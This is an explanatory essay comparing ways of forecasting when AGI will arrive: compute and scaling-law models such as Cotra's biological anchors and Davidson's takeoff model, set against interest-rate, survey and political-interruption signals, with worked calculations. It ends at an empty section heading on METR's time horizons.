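# Forecasting when AGI will arrive: economic, psychological and political indicators compared with compute trends

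## What is being forecast, and what can serve as a predictor

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around guesses about when it will arrive. These guesses are usually timelines, which are probability distributions over the arrival date that people then shorten to the median year. Most published timelines start from how fast computing power grows and how much it improves AI's capabilities. Others start from different evidence, and their dates can differ by decades.

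The best-known forecast from computing power is the model Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train a machine as capable as a human brain, projected when that much would become available, and arrived at a median of about 2050. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that analysts who put newer trend data into similar models get about 2030. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used interest rates instead. In January 2023 they found that rates on 30- to 50-year government bonds were low, and concluded that either world-changing AI is unlikely within that span or those bonds are badly mispriced. Klee, in *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril*, predicts that a system well short of AGI will cause a highly publicized mishap,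 the public will turn against the technology, and regulators will delay AGI by at least a few decades. Klee puts the chance of AGI by 2043 at 2%.

These forecasters disagree about the world, but by less than their dates suggest. They are not all forecasting the same event, and they make different assumptions about possible obstacles.

### The milestones

The definition of AGI given above follows Sarma and colleagues and is close to the one in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter is stricter, because it requires a system to work with little supervision and outperform people, whereas under the looser definition the system only has to match them. Neither definition specifies which work counts or how much of it is "most". In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that these are value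 judgments presented as technical ones, since a definition based on economic value treats all other work as worth less. They point out that definitions also differ on whether to include physical tasks. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework excludes them, while a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. This difference matters for forecasting because a robot that can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen may arrive years after a system that can do an accountant's job.

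High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the usual term in large surveys of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues describe it both as machines that outperform humans at every task and as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. The second standard is much lower, since a system could meet it and still fail at many tasks. Full automation of labor means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues take it to require economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey they draw on, by Katja Grace and colleagues, told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Respondents to that survey gave a median of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, so the wording of a question can apparently shift the median forecast by 69 years.

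Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so it is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. Forecasters often quantify this change in terms of economic growth. Some use a tenfold acceleration, while Chow and colleagues use growth of at least 30% a year, which is roughly equivalent because the world economy grows by about 3% a year. A society could have AGI for quite a while without transformative AI if law, habit or a shortage of robots kept AGI out of most workplaces.

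Definitions don't explain the whole spread of dates, because stricter definitions don't always come with later forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use one of the strictest standards in the field, "top-expert-dominating" AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. In November 2026 they gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, did not define AGI and instead asked experts when more than half of their own panel would agree that it exists. The median answer was 2050. The stricter target has the earlier date, so defining terms more carefully will not close the gap.

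### Capability, deployment and social change

Even with one definition of AGI, a forecast can refer to any of three moments, which Sarma and colleagues separate. The first is when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is when firms and the public put such systems into wide use. The third is when productivity, labor markets or relations between states measurably change. They note that the gaps between these moments can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads faster than electrical wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help deploy itself.

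Forecasts from computing power usually aim at the first of these moments because they predict what a model will be able to do in the laboratory, before any customer has bought it. Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI system, counted in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a chip. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that gives a model's prediction error from its size, its data and its compute. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years; people also use the name loosely for any steady exponential fall in the price of computation. A compute forecast combines regularities like these to estimate how many chips a given budget will buy, how large a training run those chips will allow, and how capable the resulting model should be.

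A forecast's stated target can differ from what it calculates. Cotra's model officially forecasts transformative AI, which is a claim about the whole world, but it calculates when training a sufficiently capable system will become affordable. Anyone who reads its median as the year of a new industrial revolution is also assuming quick deployment.

Economists mostly forecast growth, wages and productivity, and none of these changes much until firms have reorganized around a technology. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045; both may be correct.

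The difference in targets can reconcile the compute forecast with the bond market, but only if there is a long delay between AGI's arrival in the laboratory and its effect on the economy. If AGI exists in 2030 and spreads as slowly as electric power did in factories, it would affect growth somewhere between 2050 and 2070. A 30-year bond sold at the end of 2022 matures in 2052, so even a well-informed investor would have had little reason to demand a higher rate on it. If AGI instead takes five years to remake the economy, the growth falls well within the life of the bond, and either the compute forecast or the market is wrong. Bonds that run for 50 years are harder to reconcile with an early AGI in either case.

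### Drivers, signals and interruptions

A factor other than compute can be relevant to the date of AGI in more than one way, and much of the argument about "economic" or "political" forecasting fails to distinguish these ways.

Investment is a driver, meaning that it makes progress faster or slower. Companies that spend more on data centers can train larger models and run more experiments. Investment could stop, and much of the growth in compute would stop with it. *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, reports a December poll in which macroeconomists named a collapse in AI spending as the likely cause of the next American recession, although their most common guess for its start was 2029 or later. According to the same post, the largest data-center companies plan to increase capital spending by $500 billion over 2026 levels. Extrapolating a compute trend to 2035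 therefore assumes that investors will keep paying for it.

If Chow and colleagues are right, bond yields can help predict when AI will arrive. People who expect to be far richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so lenders charge more, and high yields can be a sign that AI is near. Yields can serve as a predictor without having any influence on AI. If a central bank pushed long-term rates up tomorrow, AGI would not arrive any sooner, and would probably arrive a little later because data centers would cost more to finance.

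A signal needs a dependable connection with the thing it is supposed to indicate. Somebody has to know something about the future of AI and act on it in a way that changes a number other people can read. The weakness is that other causes change the same number. Chow and colleagues mention slowing population growth and longer retirements, both of which affect interest rates independently of AI, though they expect economic growth of 30% a year to outweigh such influences. To assess a driver, we need to know what would happen to AI progress if the driver changed and everything else stayed the same. A long history of the two moving together does not tell us this.

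Forecasters who build on compute already use economic signals. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how capable an AI must be before the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In one of their three methods, they fit a curve relating AI capability to the leading developer's annual revenue, guess how much revenue such an AI would bring in, and read the required capability off the curve. This method uses revenue only as an indicator of capability, although revenue also contributes to AI progress by paying for new data centers.

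One variable can therefore have two roles, and investment is the clearest example. Sarma and colleagues treat spending by the large technology firms as an implicit forecast, because the firms are betting their own money, but they also give reasons to discount it. The firms that spend the most often make the boldest claims about AGI, so the spending and the claims may reinforce each other without outside evidence. A firm may also spend heavily because it fears a rival will get there first, whatever it believes about when AGI will arrive. A forecast can also influence the outcome it predicts. Moore's Law began as a description, but the semiconductor industry then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

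A ban or a war can interrupt a trend that showed no sign of stopping. Klee's example is nuclear power. In March 1979 the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the construction of nuclear plants worldwide peaked that year, and American regulators authorized no new reactor until 2012, while electricity sales roughly doubled. A forecast of reactor construction extrapolated from 1978 data would have been badly wrong, and further study of reactors would not have helped. This is only a single analogy for AI, and Klee does not calculate the 2% from anything; the essay opens by doubting that anyone can attach an exact probability to AGI by 2043. Still, such an interruption is possible, and extrapolating a compute trend does not account for it.

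Some compute-based forecasters now deliberately exclude interruptions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group to which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead belong, stated that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Until then its members had not settled whether to assume this, and some had assumed one thing while their published notes implied another. Because their forecast is conditional on nobody intervening, it does not contradict Klee's prediction that somebody will.

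A planner who wants an actual date has to combine the forecast for uninterrupted progress with the chance of an interruption. Suppose AGI by 2035 has a 60% chance if nothing interferes, and there is a one-in-three chance of an interruption long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 40%. This calculation assumes that the chance of an interruption doesn't depend on the pace of progress, which may well be wrong. Klee's accident requires an AI capable enough to cause a scandal, so faster progress makes the interruption more likely and probably brings it forward.

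### RAND's rating of the signals

Sarma and colleagues wrote their review for RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, which published it in April 2026. The review covers surveys, prediction markets, compute models and trend extrapolation, but the researchers do not endorse a date for AGI's arrival. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They do not call it a systematic review, because much of the literature is on blogs and forecasting platforms. One table rates the robustness of six signals commonly cited in strategy discussions.

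| Signal | Robustness | What it indicates | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | Physical resources available for training | Compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Industry's belief in near-term progress | Markets can be irrational, with bubbles or underinvestment |
| Shift of timelines toward earlier dates | High | Direction of movement across surveys, prediction markets and models | Definitions vary and participant pools have biases |
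| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | Whether more compute and data still improve models as before | Could break with new architectures, training methods or metrics |
| Specific timeline predictions | Low | Point estimates from various methods | No track record; small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Economic impact forecasts | Low | Projections of output and employment | No consensus across disciplines; speed of adoption unclear |

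The ratings in the middle column concern the consistency and independence of each signal, "not its predictive accuracy for specific timelines", according to a note under the table. A signal can therefore be rated "High" without accurately predicting when AGI will arrive. Even if compute grew at a steady rate and several independent groups measured the same figure, a forecaster who did not know how much compute AGI requires could not derive a date from it.

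The column is a little generous even on its own terms. Sarma and colleagues rate the shift toward earlier dates highly partly because several methods show it, but elsewhere in the review they warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. If the people who answer surveys, trade on prediction markets and build compute models all read the same blog posts, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

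The low rating for economic impact forecasts applies to projections of output and jobs, so it doesn't count against the bond market, where yields are observed prices. The table has no row for bond yields, regulation, public opposition or war. The review largely assumes that investment and technical improvement will continue, if at varying rates. It mentions that credit tightening and public backlash could help cause another "AI winter", but doesn't develop that scenario. The remaining rows show that the difficulty for compute forecasters is getting from compute growth, which is rated high, to an arrival date, which is rated low. The continuation of scaling laws is rated medium.

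## The case from compute: turning scaling laws and hardware trends into a date

Forecasters who start from compute do so because it is the input they can measure, though they know that chips alone don't make a machine intelligent. An outsider can count the chips in a data center and estimate how many operations a training run took, but nobody has a unit for ingenuity or public mood. The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown at a fairly steady exponential rate since about 2010, and training compute predicts a language model's error surprisingly well. To turn that growth into a date, forecasters have to estimate how much compute AGI requires. Most of the argument is about this estimate, which people have tried to base on the retina, evolution and the statistics of written text.

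### Moore's Law and the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because engineers had already written vision programs that did much the same job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second. He compared this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It ran at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec thought Kasparov might plausibly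 apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Nobody can check that fraction, so the comparison doesn't add much support.

Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the computing power needed to imitate a person. He didn't expect anyone to use a $20 million machine for that, so he asked when $1,000 would buy enough computing power. He extrapolated from a century of falling prices and arrived at the 2020s. Intelligence could come later than the hardware. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050.

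In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled raising his target from a trillion operations per second in the early 1970s to 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. Between the last two estimates, he also lowered the assumed price of the computer from $10,000 to $1,000. His predicted date nevertheless remained 2020 to 2030, because computing had become cheaper faster than he had expected.

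In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) counted connections between neurons instead. Multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection gives 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil also plotted the price of computation for 49 machines going back to mechanical calculators. He found that performance per dollar was improving at an increasing rate, doubling every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's Law in the strict sense to end by 2019, but thought three-dimensional chips or some other technology would continue the curve, as transistors had after vacuum tubes. On this basis, he predicted that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010 and personal computers in the early 2020s.

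Moravec's hardware forecast turned out well. In Science Friday's interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil said the latest machine on the price curve performs 135 billion calculations per second for a dollar. At $1,000, that is 135 trillion, which meets Moravec's target in the right decade but is about 150 times short of Kurzweil's own. Supercomputers reached Kurzweil's figure two or three years late. The acceleration did not last. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, shows the performance per dollar of AI chips growing 49% a year since 2023, or doubling every 1.7 years.

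Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted that AGI will arrive in 2029. In an interview with Science Friday, he said it would require about a trillion calculations per second, which is 1/20,000 of his 2001 figure. This may have been a slip. If it wasn't, the falling price of computing can't be the reason for expecting AGI in 2029, because that much computing already cost less than $8 by 2024.

Computers as powerful as Moravec thought necessary became affordable without AGI arriving, but neither he nor Kurzweil would have thought this refuted his forecast. Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come from copying the brain, which microscopic robots would scan from inside by about 2030. Moravec came closer to what happened. He suggested that large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, would learn from big training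 sets at the factory, and that manufacturers would then copy the result into every robot.

That suggestion points to the main flaw in both forecasts, which estimated the computing power needed to run a mind rather than to train one. The economist Robin Hanson came near this problem in a written exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998), when he asked whose computer mattered. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, he reasoned, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. He offered this as an awkward implication, but AI companies have since done something like the first half of it. Forecasters now track the compute that one developer puts into one training run.

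### What the scaling laws measured

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They found that loss fell along smooth power-law curves as they increased the model's size, data or compute. Some of these curves held over a ten-millionfold range. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5% when neither data nor compute was limiting performance.

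Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted their loss with the formula that most forecasters now use:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The researchers estimated the other values from their runs: E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

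Training compute is approximately C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backward through the network to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

The two teams disagreed about how to divide a given amount of compute between model size and data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model more than five times larger and used less than twice the data. Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both by a factor of about three. They tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind had used similar compute to train an earlier model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters on 300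 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did perform better.

With these laws, developers could estimate a large model's loss before training it. The laws also imply that halving the part of the loss above E takes about 90 times as much compute, even when a developer divides that compute well between model size and training data. The fitted constants are less certain than the general shape, because Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2024 and got noticeably different values.

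Both papers describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, which was the main way developers scaled models until 2024. Developers now also put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning afterward. They give the model problems with checkable answers and adjust it to make successful chains of reasoning more likely. These reasoning models also use more compute when answering, because they write out long workings first. Each token takes about 2N operations to produce, so workings a hundred times as long take roughly a hundred times as much compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this inference-time scaling as a way to improve a model after training, which earlier methods mostly could not do. The formula for L doesn't account for compute used in reinforcement learning or in answering. A developer can now improve a model's performance on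 hard mathematics without reducing its loss on ordinary text, so pretraining compute alone is a poorer guide to capability than it was in 2022.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 model combined the older comparison with the brain and the newer idea of training compute. It assumes that one giant training run will produce transformative AI. Cotra thought that many interacting systems were more likely to do so, but the cost of a single run is easier to estimate. The blogger Scott Alexander goes through the calculation in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

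Cotra's forecast starts with an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, with 10¹⁵ as a central figure. Human designs are often less efficient than evolved ones, so Cotra multiplied the central figure by ten and assumed that the AI would need 10¹⁶. At roughly ten operations per parameter, that implies a network with 10¹⁵ parameters. A Japanese supercomputer could already run such a network, but nobody could come close to training it.

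The training requirement depends heavily on the horizon, Cotra's term for how long the system must wait to find out whether it did well. A slot machine player learns the result in a second, while someone who founds a company may wait ten years. Since nobody knows which horizon general intelligence requires, Cotra used three, and added three other comparisons with biology.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
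|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome, long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
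| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since they first evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is wrong. The lifetime figure multiplies 10¹⁵ operations per second by about 10⁹ seconds, or roughly 30 years. The evolution figure multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and by 10⁵ operations per second per animal, with a nematode worm as the average animal. The lifetime anchor has since failed in its simplest form, because xAI's Grok 4 was not AGI even though Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the lifetime figure.

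Cotra then projected three trends. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Cotra assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. According to CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety center, the model caps this decline at a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, reducing it about tenfold per decade.

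The medium-horizon anchor, for example, requires a run of 10³³ FLOP, which would have cost $10 quadrillion in 2020, far more than world output. By 2041, better algorithms would have cut the requirement by a factor of about 130 and the price of computation would have fallen by a factor of about 340. The run would then cost around $235 billion, less than the roughly $256 billion the largest developer would be spending. The same arithmetic gives about 2033 for the short-horizon anchor and 2053 for the long-horizon one.

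Cotra did this with wide distributions instead of single values and combined the results using the weights. *Biological Anchors* gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100; other summaries put the median between 2050 and 2055. CeSIA reports that in 2022 Cotra revised these personal estimates to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050.

Alexander was uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, despite relying on different and sometimes bizarre reasoning. The exponential trends explain most of this agreement. The short- and long-horizon requirements differ by a factor of a million, yet the dates calculated above are only 20 years apart. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the anchors are right, but a forecaster can also be badly wrong about the requirement and still get a useful date. The growth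 rates matter more than the requirement. Cotra admitted to spending the least time on algorithmic progress, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander's later review, identifies it as the input that went most wrong.

A deeper objection is that the brain may be the wrong thing to measure. Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space, measures its diameter, and predicts that spaceships will arrive once shipbuilders can make a ship that big. The forecast would have been absurd even though ships really were getting larger. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly objected that researchers would probably find a new method that made the calculation irrelevant. Defenders answer that the brain only has to provide a rough upper limit, because if blind evolution produced general intelligence, a training process with comparable resources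 should be able to as well. That is a reasonable argument for the evolution anchor, which counts everything nature used. It gives less support to the estimates based on brain-sized networks, because nobody has shown that training one for the stated number of operations would be enough.

### The Direct Approach

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to avoid using the brain as a reference by asking how much compute a model would need before a reader could no longer tell its writing from a person's, even over a long document. A model that could reliably produce a research paper indistinguishable from a competent scientist's would have to be able to do much of the scientist's thinking.

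The scaling law can be used to estimate how much text an ideal judge needs to tell a model's writing from a human's. If E is the true unpredictability of human text, the gap between a model's loss and E measures how much evidence each token gives the judge that a machine wrote the passage. For Chinchilla the gap is about 0.25. A judge who wants odds of ten to one needs a total of 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, and would therefore identify Chinchilla's writing after about nine tokens. If the gap were ten times smaller, the judge would need ten times as many tokens. Human judges are much less perceptive than an ideal one, so Barnett and Besiroglu added a factor for how many more tokens a person would need. They then chose a length of text that matched a demanding intellectual task and used the scaling law to calculate the required compute.

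They treated the result as an upper limit, since a developer might be able to build a capable system with less compute than it takes to imitate people this closely. Reinforcement learning may already allow this, because it rewards a correct answer whether or not a human would have written it that way.

This method uses an equation instead of a questionable analogy, but its answer is at least as uncertain. Making the gap between a model's loss and E ten times smaller takes about 3 million times as much compute with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, and about 400,000 times as much with those from the 2024 reanalysis. A forecaster who misjudges the length of text or the skill of the judge by a factor of ten is therefore wrong about compute by a factor of roughly a million. The calculation also extends the scaling law far beyond any model yet trained. A small error in E hardly matters for today's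 models but would dominate the result for a model whose loss is very close to E.

### Current growth rates and a worked example

After choosing a requirement, a forecaster measures how quickly developers are approaching it. Epoch AI estimates in its November 2026 update that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced at any given time, has grown fivefold each year since 2020. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times. Among the top five models, compute has risen about 10,000-fold over the period. Training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of about 1.5, and together these account for roughly all of the growth in compute.

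The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5 times a year, which will be hard to sustain. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, accounting for about a third of the increase in compute since 2018. A run of more than nine months makes little economic sense, because a developer who waited could use better chips and methods. Frontier runs should reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in compute would drop to about 3.6 times a year. Chip supply also limits growth. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding faster than the world's supply, which they can do only until they control most of it. After that, their growth depends on chip production and on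 whether investors keep paying for it.

Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, so forecasters usually work with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. If a new method matches last year's performance with a third of the operations, the gain for that year is a factor of 3.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a central estimate of 9 times a year for the most efficient models, with a range of 3 to 40. Its researchers placed models on a common scale of capability, then isolated the effect of compute by comparing models that a developer had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. They attributed any remaining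 improvement over time to algorithms. The comparison is the difficult step, since three families of models gave rates ranging from no improvement to 50 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines hardware, investment and algorithms into growth in effective compute of about 10 times a year and calls this conservative. Epoch AI's November update lists no algorithmic rate.

Suppose that AGI requires a million times as much effective compute as the largest run so far. CeSIA reports that training compute has grown 4.2 times a year since 2010. If algorithms improve 3 times a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, effective compute grows 4.2 × 3 = 12.6 times a year. The time needed is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the growth rate:

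ln(1,000,000) / ln(12.6) = 13.8 / 2.53 ≈ 5.5 years

Other plausible rates change the answer by less than one might expect.

| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute growth per year | Years to close a millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2× | 3× | 12.6× | 5.5 |
| 5× | 2× | 10× | 6.0 |
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 4.1 |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 6.9 |
| 4.2× | none | 4.2× | 9.6 |

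Widening the gap from a million to a billion adds only 2.7 years to the first row. At the rates Cotra assumed for price, spending and algorithms, a thousandfold increase in the requirement would delay AGI by about eight years. Fast growth is the main reason compute-based forecasts have become earlier and narrower.

Cotra's estimate of 10³³ FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms, so a forecaster has to adjust for later algorithmic progress before comparing it with the 5×10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025. Five years of algorithmic gains at 3 times a year make that run equivalent to about 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. The remaining gap is about 8,000-fold, and at 12.6 times a year it closes in about three and a half years, around the beginning of 2029. Without the adjustment, the date would be a little over two years later. The date is only as reliable as the 10³³ estimate, but the calculation shows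 why analysts who put recent data into Cotra's framework get results near 2030.

### From lower error to general ability

All of these calculations assume that enough effective compute will produce general ability, which no scaling law shows. A scaling law predicts average error over all the tokens in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict. A skill such as knowing when to abandon a failing experiment may affect so few tokens that a model could reduce its average error for years and still be bad at it. Sarma and colleagues raise the same objection to forecasts from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The link between a score and general intelligence is unclear, some test questions leak into the training data, and developers who aim for a high score may get one without the underlying skill.

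The usual reply is that ability has tracked compute so far, even where nobody could explain why it should. The difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla looks trivial, but on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%. Sarma and colleagues report that the best models passed 86% by 2024, up from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is better evidence, because a single test could mislead. It combines many tests into one scale, on which capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Comparing models built in the same way matters because compute and test scores have both risen over time, as have many other things. Time alone can't explain why a model with more compute does better than a smaller one with the same recipe.

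This is good evidence that compute improves performance on tasks researchers can score, but weaker evidence that a given increase in compute always produces the same gain in ability. Epoch AI maintains a similar combined scale, the Capabilities Index. Its leading score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match. Someone who extrapolated capability from compute in early 2024 would have correctly predicted a rise, but at less than half the actual pace. The rate could rise again if methods change, or fall if the easy gains from reinforcement learning run out.

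A straight line on such a scale also doesn't give a date for AGI. The scale ranks models against each other and against the difficulty of existing tests, and no score on it marks the point where a system can do most economically valuable work. A forecaster can choose the score a competent accountant or engineer would get, but those jobs involve many things that no benchmark includes. The comparisons with the brain and with a research paper indistinguishable from a human's were attempts to supply this threshold from outside the scale, and each requires an assumption that the compute data can't test.

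## Models that add research feedback and measured task length

The most detailed forecasting models since 2023 include a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. They estimate how much work AI can take over at each level of effective compute, and how much faster effective compute then grows. If AI doubled the pace of research, the next improvement would come sooner and would in turn speed up the search for the one after it. Cotra's 2020 model leaves out this loop, since algorithms in it improve at a fixed rate until transformative AI arrives. This implies that an AI able to do nearly every job would not help improve AI, which is hard to believe because it could presumably write code and run experiments.

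### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how long AI "takeoff" would last. Forecasters use that term for the passage from merely useful AI to AI that outclasses people. Davidson defined AGI as AI that can do every cognitive task in the economy as well as people can. His central guess was that training it would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the same as Cotra's long-horizon anchor. An AI able to do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would need about a ten-thousandth as much. Between the two levels, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute rises.

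At each short time step in the model, spending and chip prices set the size of the largest training run, and that size, adjusted for better algorithms, determines the share of tasks AI can do. AI then helps human researchers improve chips and algorithms faster, and the next step starts from those improvements. AI also raises economic output, and once its value becomes obvious, investors put a growing share of that output into chips and training.

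The work that still needs people limits the speed of this feedback loop until very little of that work is left. Suppose AI does 60% of research work almost instantly, and people spend all their time on the remaining 40%. Research then goes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. With 90% of the work automated it goes 10 times as fast, and with 99% it goes 100 times as fast, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. The limit is a little weaker in Davidson's equations, because extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage of work on another. The equations also assume that each improvement is harder to find than the last.

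If effective compute grew tenfold a year with no feedback, crossing the ten-thousandfold gap between 20% and full automation would take four years. Davidson's median was about three years, with roughly a one-in-four chance of less than one year. The size of the gap is a guess, as is the training requirement.

### GATE

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model that Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates how fast spending on AI grows, which Davidson's model leaves to the user. One part of GATE converts money into effective compute through more chips, better chips and better algorithms. Another uses the effective compute of the largest training run to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do, and the chips not used for training then do those tasks. The rest is a fairly standard model of economic growth, in which a far-sighted planner divides each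 year's output between consumption and investment. As AI automates more tasks, chips earn a higher return, so the planner buys more of them.

| Model | Technical inputs | Economic inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | Compute needed for full automation; gap between 20% and full automation; returns to research on chips and algorithms | Growth in spending on training, chips and research; how much it speeds up once AI proves its value; how easily one task can stand in for another |
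| GATE | Compute needed for full automation; share of tasks AI can do below that level; returns to research; physical limits on efficiency | How much people value future consumption; how easily one task can stand in for another; cost of expanding investment quickly; wear on chips and other capital |

With GATE's default settings, simulated spending on AI is far higher from the start than what companies actually spent. Investors may be greatly underinvesting, or they may reasonably doubt the automation that the model assumes. GATE can't show which explanation is right, because its users set the amount of compute needed for full automation. It is better for tracing the economic consequences of a technical assumption than for forecasting when AGI will arrive.

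### METR's time horizons

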